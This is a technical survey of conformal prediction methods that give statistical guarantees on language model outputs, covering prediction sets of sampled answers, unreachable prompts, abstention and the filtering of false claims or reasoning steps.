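For the X-rays, this would cut the radiologist's work from 12,000 reports to about 2,500. Limiting Conformal Language Modeling to ten samples per prompt wasn't a good alternative, because 82% of its X-ray calibrations then failed. The savings for human experts are still estimates, since Kladny and colleagues used automatic judges throughout. They also relaxed the standard for X-ray reports because the original rule, which required all 14 labels to match, accepted too few.

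The difference in set size is harder to interpret because sequential greedy filtering has only a marginal guarantee, while Conformal Language Modeling has a two-level one. To compare them, the researchers converted the two-level guarantee into a marginal one by assuming zero coverage for the fraction δ of calibration sets where the guarantee may fail. Actual coverage in those cases is usually only a little below target. Conformal Language Modeling therefore had to be more conservative than a 70% marginal target requires, which probably explains part of the difference in size.

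The filters also use up calibration data. On news summaries, sets averaged 3.3 answers with sampling alone and 3.7 with both filters.

### Conf-Gen

*Conf-Gen* (Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends conformal risk control to generative models and goes back to a single threshold, λ. The user defines a measure of success and a selection rule, which turns a sequence of sampled outputs into what the user will see. A larger λ makes the rule more cautious. Calibration picks the smallest λ whose average success on the n calibration prompts is at least (n+1)(1−α)/n. With 200 prompts and α = 10%, that means at least 181 successes and so at most 19 failures, the same number that conformal risk control allows.

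Conformal risk control requires that more caution never reduces success for any prompt. The main theoretical change in *Conf-Gen* is to require this only on average, given both the threshold chosen from the calibration data and the threshold that would result from adding the new case to that data. The rest of the proof is the same as for conformal risk control.

Sets of sampled answers don't need this relaxation, since adding an answer can't make a successful set fail. The relaxation matters when the user sees only one output, as when a system tries a series of increasingly capable models and returns the first answer that seems right. A stronger model will sometimes do worse than a weaker one on a particular question, which breaks the original requirement but may satisfy the relaxed one. Users can't easily verify the relaxed requirement, so for these systems the guarantee depends on a judgement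 about how the models behave.

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues repeated the TriviaQA test with LLaMA-13B, 20 samples per question and 2,000 calibration questions. They used the MAX score as a stopping rule and removed exact duplicates. For most coverage targets between 62% and 84%, their sets were smaller than those from Conformal Language Modeling. At 85% and above, the threshold became infinite and the sets grew to their maximum size, which didn't happen with Conformal Language Modeling.

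*Conf-Gen* attributes the larger sets in earlier work to calibrating each threshold on a separate part of the data. Sequential greedy filtering does split the data this way, but Conformal Language Modeling tests its three thresholds together. Different guarantees may explain part of the gap in set size, because *Conf-Gen* promises only marginal coverage and mentions no adjustment for the difference. With 2,000 calibration questions and α = 20%, the two-level guarantee requires an observed failure rate about 1.5 percentage points lower than marginal coverage does.

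Forcing the model to give a different answer each time made the sets larger than independent sampling did. The first answer was often right and most questions had few correct answers, so the forced alternatives were mostly wrong.

In a test with an AI agent that carries out tasks on websites, each sample was a complete attempt at a task. A language model estimated how much of the task each attempt had completed, and another judged whether it had succeeded. A single attempt succeeded about 60% of the time. *Conf-Gen* could guarantee a success rate above 65% with an average of under two attempts, and nearly 80% with more attempts. For tasks like booking a hotel, *Conf-Gen* suggests running the attempts in a simulation and letting the user choose which one to carry out.

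*Conf-Gen*, GPS and sequential greedy filtering have each been tested against Conformal Language Modeling but not against one another, so there is no direct evidence about which of the three is best.

### Which answer is correct

All these methods guarantee that at least one answer in the set is acceptable, but they don't identify which one. In the toy case where p is 0.3, seven samples contain an acceptable answer 92% of the time, but an answer picked at random from the seven is acceptable only 30% of the time.

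The model's own scores may not help a reader find the acceptable answer in a set. In one of Quach and colleagues' examples, the model summarised a news story about boat debris that probably drifted to Oregon after the 2011 tsunami in Japan. The method drew 19 samples and kept eight. Only the last of the eight was acceptable, and it had the second-lowest quality score. It also meant almost the same as a summary the judge rejected, so even a careful reader would have struggled to pick it out.

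How much this matters depends on whether the user can check the answers. A programmer can run each program in the set against tests and keep one that passes, but a doctor has no such test for an X-ray report. In Kladny and colleagues' comparison, Conformal Language Modeling returned an average of 14 reports per X-ray to give a 70% chance that at least one was acceptable. Checking them all against the image could easily take longer than writing a new report.

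The user also can't tell from a set whether it is one of the failures that the guarantee allows. For another X-ray, Quach and colleagues' method stopped after five reports, none of which was acceptable. Two correctly described an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs but added a finding that the radiologist had not reported.

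## Proofs and tests for prompts where no sampled answer is correct

Calibration can determine which sampled answers to keep, but it can't add an answer that the model never produced. This limits the coverage of every method that builds its sets only from samples.

### The sampling ceiling

Call a prompt reachable if at least one of the answers sampled for it within the budget is acceptable. A set that contains only sampled answers can succeed only when the prompt is reachable, so

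P(the set contains an acceptable answer) ≤ P(the prompt is reachable).

If 25% of prompts yield no acceptable answer within the budget, coverage can't exceed 75%, and a 90% target is impossible.

The rank argument doesn't get around this limit, because it applies to all strings that score within the threshold, not only the sampled ones. If the user gives each unreachable calibration prompt the worst possible score and asks for 90% coverage, the threshold rises to that score, as it can with answer frequencies in multiple choice. The user then gets every sample for every prompt, but coverage is still only 75%.

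*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* reports this pattern for three small open models on six question-answering datasets, with 50 sampled answers per question. At a 90% target, coverage equalled the share of reachable questions in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. Coverage reached 90% in only two combinations. It was lowest, at 20.7%, for Gemma-4-E4B on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, where the sets averaged only 1.7 distinct answers. Over all six datasets, the share of reachable questions was slightly higher for a larger model, at 66.0% for Qwen3-32B compared with 61.1% for Qwen3-8B.

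### The narrower promise when papers drop unreachable prompts

Some methods assume that every prompt is reachable, or leave the unreachable ones out of both calibration and testing. The rank argument then applies to the reachable prompts alone. If the reachable calibration and test prompts are exchangeable with one another, it guarantees

P(the set contains an acceptable answer | at least one sampled answer is acceptable) ≥ 1−α.

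When 75% of prompts are reachable and α is 10%, this guarantees success on only 0.75 × 90% = 67.5% of all prompts. The measured coverage will still be about 90%, because the test leaves out the prompts that must fail. A user can't leave them out, because identifying them requires knowing the right answers.

In *SAFER*, Wang, Fan and Wang (2025) tested TRON with the unreachable questions left in. TRON is an earlier method that calibrates the number of samples without allowing for such questions. With OpenChat-3.5 on TriviaQA, its error rate was above 6%, against a target of 3%.

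### Computing the lowest achievable error level

The simplest remedy is to estimate the ceiling and tell the user which error levels are possible. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* does this in three steps.

1. Sample the full budget of answers for each of the n calibration prompts and count the unreachable ones, u.
2. Report u/(n+1) as the lowest achievable error level.
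3. If the user's α is at or above that level, use conformal risk control to choose a confidence threshold, counting every unreachable prompt as a failure.

With n = 1,000 calibration prompts, of which u = 250 are unreachable, the reported minimum is 250/1,001, or 24.98%. The third step requires α to be at least (u+1)/(n+1), or 25.07%, so the reported minimum is too low by 1/(n+1). That is only 0.1 percentage points with 1,000 prompts, but it would be 3.2 points with 30.

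A larger problem is that the minimum is only an estimate. Suppose 25% of prompts are unreachable and the user asks for α = 24%. The true failure rate can't be below 25%, but about 22% of calibration sets of this size will, by chance, contain few enough unreachable prompts for the method to accept the request.

The experiments tested five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on 4,000 questions from each of six datasets, including medical and financial ones, with 20 samples per question. Coverage typically missed the target when α was below the estimated minimum, and met it or came close when α was above. Larger sampling budgets lowered the minimum, but with diminishing returns. A stricter judge raised it, so the minimum depends on the judge as well as the model and the budget. Prediction sets shrank as α grew, and merging near-duplicate answers shrank them further. The method never abstains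 on individual prompts.

### SAFER

SAFER replaces the estimated minimum with a statistical upper limit, then removes doubtful answers. The sampling stage has error level α, and the filtering stage has a separate error level β.

In the first stage, the user counts how many calibration prompts remain without an acceptable answer after one sample, two samples and so on, up to a maximum. For each number of samples, the Clopper–Pearson method gives an upper confidence limit on the true failure rate. The user takes the smallest number of samples whose limit is at most α. With 200 calibration prompts, α = 10% and δ = 5%, this allows at most 12 failures, the same cutoff as in Conformal Language Modeling. If nine samples leave 13 failures and ten leave 12, the method draws ten samples for every new prompt. If the maximum of 20 samples still leaves 15, the method treats α = 10% as unattainable and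 returns no sets for any prompt at that error level.

Trying many sample sizes doesn't require a correction for multiple tests. Extra samples never add failures, so the search amounts to fixed-sequence testing from the largest sample size down.

The second stage keeps only the calibration prompts that the chosen number of samples can reach. Conformal risk control then sets a threshold on an uncertainty score so that filtering removes every acceptable answer from at most a share β of such prompts. As in sequential greedy filtering, the stages' success rates multiply, so the overall failure rate is at most

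1 − (1−α)(1−β) = α + β − αβ.

For α = 5% and β = 10%, the limit is 14.5%.

Wang and colleagues tested five open models on TriviaQA, CoQA (questions about a passage) and ScienceQA. At these settings, average error rates on TriviaQA were 12.5% to 13.8%. On CoQA, with α = 25% and β = 10%, average error rates were 27% to 31%, against a limit of 32.5%. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, filtering reduced the average set size from 7.9 answers to 5.5.

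The paper states the combined limit as a two-level guarantee, but conformal risk control bounds the second stage's failures only on average over calibration sets, so more than δ of calibration sets could exceed the limit. The results are consistent with this. OpenChat-3.5 averaged 13.8% on TriviaQA with a spread of about 1.6 percentage points, so a substantial share of runs probably exceeded 14.5%, although noise in the test data accounts for some of the spread.

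### Predicting which prompts are reachable

The matchability approach sorts prompts before the model answers them. A classifier trained on separate labelled questions uses only the wording of a new question to predict whether the samples will include the reference answer, and labels the question reachable if it predicts they will. This label is available when the system is in use, unlike true reachability. The user calibrates on the questions labelled reachable and applies the guarantee to new questions with the same label.

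The classifier makes mistakes. Let ρ be the share of questions labelled reachable that are actually unreachable. Within the labelled group,

1 − α − ρ ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − ρ.

The upper limit on coverage is again the sampling ceiling, 1−ρ. For the lower limit, the new question's score is at or below the threshold with probability at least 1−α, by the rank argument. When the threshold rises to the worst possible score, unreachable questions also meet this condition, even though their sets contain no correct answer. These questions make up at most ρ of the group, so coverage is at least 1−α−ρ. With α = 10% and ρ = 20%, coverage is between 70% and 80%.

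*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction* tested this on five models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, using 2,104 questions from the same six datasets. Where the classifier was usable, coverage averaged 74% in the labelled group and 65% over all questions. Coverage improved because the selected questions were easier, and it was still well short of 90%. The classifier had an average AUROC of only 0.67. Classifiers trained on one model's results scored 0.78 on another model's, but both models had answered the same questions, so this doesn't show that the classifiers would work on new questions.

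### Estimating the probability of unseen answers

In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) keep the coverage guarantee over all prompts. Their method, CPQ, does this by using prediction sets that can include a symbol meaning "everything else", much like Mouzouni's flag for answers outside the sample.

CPQ decides when to add it by estimating the missing mass, the probability that the next sample would be an answer not yet seen. The Good–Turing rule estimates this as N₁/t, where t is the number of samples and N₁ is the number of answers that have appeared exactly once. The reason is that any one of the t samples, had it come last, would have been new only if no other sample had the same answer, and this is true of N₁ of them.

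Suppose a user asks for the year of an event and draws ten samples, grouped by meaning:

| Answer | Times sampled |
|---|---|
| 1912 | 5 |
| 1911 | 2 |
| 1910 | 1 |
| 1913 | 1 |
| 1921 | 1 |

Three answers appear once, so the estimated missing mass is 3/10, or 30%. CPQ decides whether to continue by estimating how much another sample would reduce the missing mass. The estimate is 2N₂/t², where N₂ is the number of answers that have appeared exactly twice and t is the number of samples drawn so far. Here it is 2 × 1/100, or two percentage points. Sampling stops when the estimate falls below a cutoff, which the user tunes on separate labelled prompts to fit an average sampling budget. The estimate is zero before any answer has appeared twice, so in practice the user needs to draw a minimum number of samples first.

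Each sampled answer then gets a score of one minus its estimated probability, and the symbol gets two minus the missing mass. If the five answers share the remaining 70% in proportion to their counts, 1912 scores 0.65, 1911 scores 0.86 and the other three score 0.93. The symbol scores 1.70, so it always enters the prediction set last. For a calibration prompt whose correct answer is missing from the samples, CPQ uses the symbol's score. Every prompt therefore has a score, and the usual rank argument gives coverage of at least 1−α for any α and any budget.

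The symbol counts as a success in this coverage. If 25% of prompts are unreachable and the target is 90%, the symbol must appear on at least 15% of prompts, and on more if it sometimes appears where the samples include the right answer.

Noorani and colleagues compared CPQ with two earlier methods, to which they added the same symbol. In each comparison, all three methods used the same average number of samples. The tests used Llama-3-8B for questions about geometric shapes and dates, and Mixtral-8x7B for the maths problems in GSM8K. The last three columns give the share of sets that included the symbol.

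| Dataset | Coverage target | CPQ | Sequential greedy filtering | Conformal Language Modeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 60% | 7% | 38% | 40% |
| GSM8K | 95% | 16% | 61% | 70% |
| Dates | 70% | 25% | 51% | 32% |

CPQ met all three targets. On GSM8K, 79% of its sets contained the correct answer without the symbol, 16% contained the symbol and 5% had neither. On dates, the shares were 46%, 25% and 29%. The comparison favours CPQ somewhat, because the other methods were not designed to use the symbol. Conformal Language Modeling also has to meet a two-level guarantee, which is hard with only 125 to 150 calibration prompts.

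*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction* later tested CPQ on 29 combinations of newer models and datasets, where CPQ did much worse. At a 90% coverage target, CPQ's calibration rule added an abstention label, which plays the same role as the symbol, to 84.8% of sets. The correct answer was missing from the samples in only 38.4% of those cases, and coverage was 98.7%. The paper's own detector examines the sampled answers, unlike the classifier above. It added the label to 45.9% of sets, was right in 56.9% of those cases, and reached 92.4% coverage.

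This is probably because missing mass measures what the model might say next, not whether it has already said something correct. If a model gives the same wrong year ten times, the estimated missing mass is zero. The Good–Turing estimate had an AUROC of only 0.55 for detecting missing answers, barely better than guessing. Calibration preserves coverage here, but only by adding the symbol to most sets.

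### Releasing only answers that pass a test

A system that shows either one answer or none avoids the sampling ceiling, because withholding an answer doesn't count as a failure. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024), the system generates a main answer and ten extra samples from the model, then prompts the model to judge how many of the samples agree with the main answer. The system replies "I don't know" if agreement is below a threshold.

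The loss is 1 if the system gives a wrong answer, and 0 if it answers correctly or abstains. A higher threshold can only turn answers into abstentions, so the loss never rises with caution and conformal risk control can set the threshold. The guarantee is

P(the system answers and is wrong) ≤ α.

This probability is over all prompts, including those where the system abstains. If the system answers 200 of 1,000 prompts, α = 10% allows 100 wrong answers on average, which is half of the answers users see.

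In tests with Gemini Pro, an early Google model, the method kept this error rate within its limit on TriviaQA and on Temporal Sequences, a reasoning dataset with longer answers. Using agreement between samples led to fewer abstentions than using the model's own probabilities on Temporal Sequences, and about as many on TriviaQA. The true error rate on Temporal Sequences could be up to five percentage points higher than measured, because the judge sometimes accepted wrong answers.

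*Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) instead bounds the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of bad answers among those released from a batch.

1. Train a predictor on labelled examples to score how likely an answer is to be acceptable.
2. Give each new answer the p-value (1 + b)/(n+1), where b is the number of bad calibration answers that score at least as high.
3. Sort the p-values of the m new answers. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/m, and release those k answers.

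Suppose there are ten new answers, α is 10%, and the smallest p-values are 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.07 and 0.09, with the rest above 0.10. The fourth p-value is below its cutoff of 0.04 and no later p-value meets its cutoff, so the user releases four answers. The probability that an answer is bad and has a p-value of at most t is at most t. Among m answers, a cutoff of αk/m therefore lets through at most about αk bad ones, which is a share α of the k released. The full proof also accounts for the fact that the cutoff depends on the data.

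Gui and colleagues tested this with two older models, OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B, on TriviaQA and CoQA, and with a small image-to-text model on chest X-ray reports. The false discovery rate stayed within its target. At α = 5% on TriviaQA, the method released about half of the acceptable answers from LLaMA-2-13B but almost none from the weaker OPT-13B. Since about 75% of LLaMA-2's answers were acceptable, the method must have withheld roughly 60% of all its answers. These withheld answers don't affect the false discovery rate, but each would be a failure under coverage over all prompts.

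The false discovery rate also counts a batch with no released answers as having no errors. For a batch of one, it is the probability of releasing a bad answer, so limiting it gives the same guarantee as conformal abstention. A user who answers prompts one at a time may instead want to limit P(wrong | answered). Conformal risk control can't do this directly, because this probability can rise under a stricter threshold, as can the share of false statements in a response.

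Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, bound this share with a two-level guarantee. They fix the candidate thresholds in advance and, for each one, compute a Bonferroni-corrected upper confidence limit on the error rate among the answers it would release. They then choose the threshold that releases the most answers among those with a limit of at most α. If no threshold qualifies, the method reports that α is unattainable. In the earlier example, a limit of 10% would allow about 20 wrong answers among the 200 released, compared with 100 under conformal abstention. Dong and Shinnou report that error rates stayed within their limits across seven models. However, the algorithm printed in the paper takes the candidate thresholds from the calibration data and omits the Bonferroni correction, so the proof does not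 apply to it.

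## Proofs and tests for removing false claims from a response

If a system withholds a long answer because one sentence is doubtful, the user also loses everything the answer got right. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) remove only the doubtful claims. Their method, conformal factuality, gives the user a single shortened response and bounds the probability that it still contains anything false.

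### Correctness as entailment

Mohri and Hashimoto count a response as correct when a reference entails it, meaning that the response must be true if the reference is. The reference can be a model answer or a broad source such as Wikipedia. Making a response less specific can only help it meet this standard. If a model wrongly says that Abraham Lincoln was born in Indiana, changing the answer to "the United States" makes it correct. An empty response always counts as correct, because every reference entails it.

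A response also defines a prediction set, namely all the statements that entail it. For "Lincoln was born in Kentucky", the set includes a birth in Louisville, in Hodgenville or anywhere else in the state. The set covers the reference answer, a farm in Hodgenville, exactly when the response is correct, so coverage can be checked without listing the set.

### From claims to a threshold

In practice, the method makes a response less specific by deleting claims. Calibration has five steps.

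1. Generate a response to each of the n calibration prompts and split it into claims.
2. Give each claim a confidence score, where higher means more likely to be true.
3. Have a judge label each claim as true or false according to the reference.
4. For each prompt, find its lowest safe threshold. This is the lowest value such that no false claim scores above it.
5. Sort the n thresholds from smallest to largest and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th.

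For a new prompt, the user generates a response, splits and scores it in the same way, keeps the claims that score above the calibrated threshold and merges them into one text. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) emphasizes that the judge and the score are different. The judge compares a claim with the reference, while the score only estimates how likely the claim is to be wrong, so it is available without a reference.

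Suppose a model describes Marie Curie in five claims:

| Claim | Confidence | True? |
|---|---|---|
| She was a physicist and chemist | 0.97 | Yes |
| She won two Nobel Prizes | 0.93 | Yes |
| She was born in Warsaw | 0.84 | Yes |
| She was born in 1869 | 0.61 | No |
| She was the first woman to teach at the University of Paris | 0.48 | Yes |

The lowest safe threshold is 0.61, because anything lower would let the wrong birth year through. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) explains that a prompt's conformal score is the confidence of its highest-scoring false claim. A response with no false claims needs no filtering, so its threshold is zero.

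With 50 calibration prompts and α = 20%, the formula gives ⌈51 × 0.8⌉ = 41, so the user takes the 41st smallest threshold. If that is 0.80, the Curie response keeps its first three claims and loses the false claim and the true one about the University of Paris, for a retention of 60%. Better scores would rank more of the true claims above the false ones, and so keep more true claims at the same error level.

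The judge needs to label each claim only once. If the responses were not split into claims, the judge would have to check every shortened version of every calibration response.

### The proof and its assumptions

The proof is the rank argument again. The new prompt also has a lowest safe threshold, although nobody knows it. If the 51 prompts are exchangeable, it is no higher than the calibrated threshold with probability at least 41/51, or 80.4%. The calibrated threshold is then safe for the new prompt too, and every claim that survives is true. In general,

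1−α ≤ P(the filtered response is correct) ≤ 1−α + 1/(n+1).

The lower bound holds for any α of at least 1/(n+1), which is about 2% with 50 prompts. The upper bound also requires the filter to fail whenever the calibrated threshold is below the prompt's own threshold, which it does because lowering a threshold only adds claims and can't remove a false one. Ties can break the upper bound. If a model already gives entirely true responses to 95% of prompts and α is 10%, most thresholds tie at zero, the filter removes nothing, and the share of entirely true responses stays at 95%.

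Both bounds apply to the list of surviving claims. To extend them to the text the user reads, Mohri and Hashimoto assume that merging the claims neither adds nor removes any. They used GPT-4 to merge, with instructions to add nothing, but it sometimes did anyway. In one example, GPT-4 had to sum three powers of the imaginary number i and got one wrong. The filter removed the incorrect power and the final answer, which left two correct powers. When merging, GPT-4 substituted these into the sum, a step that was not in the original solution. The new line happened to be true, but no judge had labelled it.

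### What "80% correct" allows

The guarantee applies to whole responses. At α = 20%, up to one response in five may contain false claims, with no limit on how many each contains. The share of all claims that are false could therefore be much lower or much higher than 20%. If every response has ten claims and one in five responses contains a single false one, 2% of all claims are false. A system that returned 80 empty responses and 20 that each consisted of one false claim would also meet the guarantee, but every claim its users saw would be false.

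An empty response counts as a success because it contains nothing false, so the method can reach almost any error level with any model. The goal in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) therefore also says that the filtered answer should still be useful for the query. Conformal factuality doesn't guarantee this, so retention has to be measured separately.

Mohri and Hashimoto also give a partial-correctness version, which tolerates some false claims. The user chooses a share a, and the guarantee becomes

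P(at least a share a of the surviving claims are true) ≥ 1−α.

Deleting a true claim can lower this share, so a threshold counts as safe only if every higher threshold is safe too. In the Curie example, 80% of the five claims are true. Deleting only the last one leaves three true claims out of four, or 75%. With a = 75%, the lowest safe threshold is zero and no claims need to be deleted. With a = 80%, it is 0.61 again, because the thresholds between 0.48 and 0.61 fail. Only the lower bound holds for this version. Mohri and Hashimoto tested this version with a between 70% and 90% and found that it saved few additional claims.

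### Component selection in Conformal Language Modeling

A year earlier, Quach and colleagues had included a similar filter in Conformal Language Modeling. It splits every answer in the prediction set into sentences and selects those with a confidence score at or above a threshold γ. The guarantee has two levels:

P( P(every selected sentence is correct | calibration set) ≥ 1−α ) ≥ 1−δ.

They calibrate γ with *Learn then Test*, counting a calibration prompt as a failure if any selected sentence is wrong. Among the values that pass, they use the one that selects the most sentences. During calibration, they apply the filter to all 20 sampled answers, even though the final prediction set usually contains fewer. This is conservative, since a subset of the answers can't contain more wrong sentences than all 20, and it lets them calibrate γ separately from the stopping rule. Both guarantees then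 hold together with probability at least 1−2δ.

In tests on X-ray reports and news summaries, a separately trained classifier selected more sentences than the language model's own probabilities did. A model's probability for a sentence depends on the text before it, so a correct sentence that follows a wrong one can get a low score. The standard of correctness was weak, however. A sentence counted as correct if its ROUGE-L score against some sentence in the human reference was at least 0.4. "There is edema" scores about 0.86 against "There is no edema", so a sentence could state the opposite of the radiologist's finding and still count as correct.

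### Early tests with GPT-4

Mohri and Hashimoto ran their experiments in the winter of 2023–24 and used GPT-4 to write, split, score and merge the responses. They took 50 prompts from each of three datasets: FActScore (requests for biographies), Natural Questions (real Google searches) and MATH. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels in earlier studies. They counted subjective claims as true and unverifiable ones as false.

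They split each dataset in half at random 1,000 times, set the threshold on one half and measured correctness on the other. The averages matched the targets closely. This was almost certain in advance, because random halves of a fixed pool are exchangeable by construction and the theorem therefore applies whatever the prompts are. The test shows that the procedure was implemented correctly, but not that a threshold would work on prompts from another source.

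Correctness varied between splits with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. Some of this variation is noise from measuring correctness on only 25 prompts, but the calibration half was just as small. A user who calibrated on 25 prompts and asked for 80% correctness could easily get 70%.

The best practical score was how often a claim appeared in five additional responses to the same prompt. Filtering with this score raised the share of entirely correct biographies from about 25% to 80% while keeping around half of the claims. On Natural Questions, removing a quarter of the claims raised correctness by about 15 percentage points. On MATH, a similar gain required removing only about a tenth.

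Biographies started so low partly because they contain many claims. If each of 13 claims has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, all of them are true only 25% of the time. At α = 20%, the method removed about half of the claims from most biographies, rather than deleting the hard biographies entirely and leaving the rest intact. For example, it removed the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy's date and place of birth and his award nominations but kept an account of his career. It removed every claim from the biography of a Colombian high jumper, and the user got a suggestion to try a search engine.

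Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, repeated the test with a newer model, Llama-3.3-70B, on 682 biographies and 500 MATH problems. The guarantee held again at every target. On MATH, however, at targets of 60% correctness or higher, the filtered solutions very often failed to reach the right final answer. A solution with missing steps may be useless, unlike a biography with half its facts missing.

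### Steps that depend on one another

Deleting one step of an argument can leave later steps without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem about points on a straight line. The model wrote two expressions for the slope, then continued with "Setting these equal gives". Conformal factuality deleted the second expression, which was correct, and kept the sentence that referred to it. The response counted as correct because every remaining claim was true, but a reader could no longer follow it.

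Rubin-Toles and colleagues propose a stricter standard, coherent factuality, which requires each claim to be deducible from the prompt, accepted background knowledge and the claims before it. What counts as background depends on the question. A proof can normally use the fact that √2 is irrational, but not if that is what it has to prove.

The method needs a graph of which claims depend on which. A language model builds this graph by listing the premises of each claim. Each claim also gets a risk score, where higher means more likely to be wrong. The filter keeps the claims below a risk limit, then deletes any that depend, directly or indirectly, on a removed claim. Suppose the two slope expressions have risks of 0.1 and 0.4, and the step that equates them has a risk of 0.2. At a limit of 0.3, ordinary filtering would keep the first slope and the equation. The graph filter would also remove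 the equation, because it depends on the second slope.

For each calibration prompt, the user finds the highest risk limit up to which every filtered version of the response is coherently factual. With 50 prompts and α = 10%, the calibrated limit is the fifth smallest of these 50 limits. By the rank argument, a new filtered response is then coherently factual with probability at least 1−α.

This lower bound holds even if the graph is wrong, as long as people judge the filtered versions directly. A bad graph might make the filter delete too much, but calibration would still count the filter's failures. The upper bound does require a good graph, because it relies on the condition that adding claims to an incoherent response never makes it coherent. A good graph also matters when annotators save work by judging each claim only once, assuming its premises are true. If the graph omits a dependency,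 these labels can make an incoherent response count as a success, and the lower bound is no longer reliable.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues calibrated with the less laborious labels on GPT-4's MATH solutions, and both bounds held when they tested against direct human judgements. GPT-4o generated the graphs, and all ten that the researchers checked by hand met their definition. Only four of ten graphs from Llama-3.1-70B did, and GPT-4o did poorly on longer solutions. Graphs for biographies made no sense and often contained cycles, since the facts of a person's life don't follow from one another.

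At 90% coherent factuality, the method kept close to 80% of the claims, and at 85% it kept nearly 90%. Ordinary conformal factuality missed its targets when judged by coherent factuality, which is the stricter standard. A simple repair is to run the ordinary filter and then delete the claims left without support, but calibration doesn't account for the errors removed in this second step. The response is therefore more correct than the user requested and loses more claims than necessary. At stricter levels, hand-made risk scores remove up to 60% of the true claims, according to *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026), which learns the scores from data instead.

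At α = 10%, 64% of the error-free responses contained a correct final answer, the same as with ordinary filtering, so coherence did not make the solutions more complete. It did make them a better starting point when Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave each filtered solution back to the model and asked it to fill in the gaps. The model's original error rate was 28%, and the table gives the rate after this second attempt.

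| α used for filtering | After coherent filtering | After ordinary filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 26% |
| 10% | 11% | 17% |
| 15% | 14% | 19% |

Stricter filtering helped when the remaining steps were coherent. It hurt when they were not, probably because it left more gaps in the argument. The completed solutions have no guarantee of their own, since the model can add new errors when it fills the gaps.

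### Keeping the steps before the first error

A user can avoid drawing a graph by treating every step as dependent on all the steps before it. The filter then keeps a prefix, an unbroken run of steps from the start of the solution, and discards the rest. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) introduces CROP, a method for calibrating where to cut.

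CROP keeps the steps of a solution, called the prefix, until one has a risk score above a threshold λ. A calibration solution counts as a failure if its prefix contains a step that annotators marked as wrong. Raising λ can only lengthen the prefix, which keeps any errors already in it, so the number of failures never decreases. Conformal risk control can therefore choose the largest λ that meets the target α. With 99 calibration solutions and α = 5%, it allows up to four failures, and the probability that a new prefix contains a marked error is at most 5%.

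In one example of CROP, a boy has 90 cards, loses 8 and buys 14, and the question is what percentage are now of one type. The model left out the lost cards and gave the new total as 104 instead of 96. That step had a risk score of 0.473, above the threshold of 0.156, so CROP kept only the two correct steps before it. A second model continued from there and reached the right answer, 33%. The last four steps of the original solution, including its wrong answer of 31%, all had risk scores below 0.05 because they followed correctly from the wrong total, so a filter that scored each step separately would have kept them.

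Cheung and colleagues compared CROP with a rule that keeps either the whole solution or none of it, calibrated to the same 5% error level. They used two sets of arithmetic problems with 2,819 solutions in total.

| Dataset | Steps kept by CROP | Steps kept by the all-or-nothing rule | Empty prefixes from CROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 97.2% | 95.8% | 0% |
| GSM8K | 81.6% | 77.9% | 6.4% |

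These gains are small, and on GSM8K the confidence intervals overlap. Many of the solutions contained no errors, so there was often nothing to cut.

The researchers then asked four small open models to finish each problem, starting from the question alone, the full solution, the output of the all-or-nothing rule or the CROP prefix. The CROP prefix gave the highest accuracy in five of the eight combinations of model and dataset, by one to six percentage points, and was about one point behind the best alternative in the other three. Among solutions that contained an error, a prefix that ended just before the first error raised accuracy by about 6 points compared with giving the model only the question. A prefix that ran past the first error lowered accuracy by 20 points, so the failures that the guarantee allows can be worse than having no prefix.

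The guarantee covers only the errors that annotators marked and doesn't extend to the final answer. It is also an average over problems, and the longest solutions and hardest problems tended to have more errors in their prefixes. Cutting at the first doubtful step also discards later steps that don't depend on it. Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried a graph that was a single chain, and for most error levels it kept fewer claims on MATH than their full graphs did. It did better on FELM, a set of reasoning problems whose solutions are closer to a straight line.

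### Generating new text in place of the errors

Some systems check a solution while the model is writing it, so that an early error doesn't spread. In *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, 2026), a checker examines each step of the solution to a science problem using rules, such as conservation of energy, and a language model's judgement. If a step fails, the system keeps the accepted steps and generates a new continuation from them. It averaged 2.16 attempts and 53 seconds per problem.

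Mo and colleagues report that their system reached 50.1% accuracy on PhyX, a physics benchmark, compared with 45.8% for GPT-4. They rate 91.7% of its output as scientifically valid, compared with 76.8% of GPT-4's. At a 90% target, the system kept 80% of its claims, while ordinary filtering kept 65%.

These results are weak evidence for the method. The system ran on a different base model, Doubao, so the comparison with GPT-4 doesn't isolate the effect of checking. The paper also gives GPT-4's accuracy as 43.5% in one place. A version without the dependency graph did better than the full system on PhyX, with 53.1% accuracy and 92.1% validity, so the graph may not have helped. One theorem states that every step before the first detected violation is correct, which would be true only if the checker never missed an error.

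Emmenegger and colleagues filter whole responses rather than individual claims. They draw 20 responses to a prompt and score each claim by how likely it is to be true, assuming the earlier claims are true. A response's score is the product of its claims' scores, so three claims at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 give 0.68. The system discards responses that score below a calibrated threshold. It then picks at random from the remaining responses and "I don't know", which is always an option.

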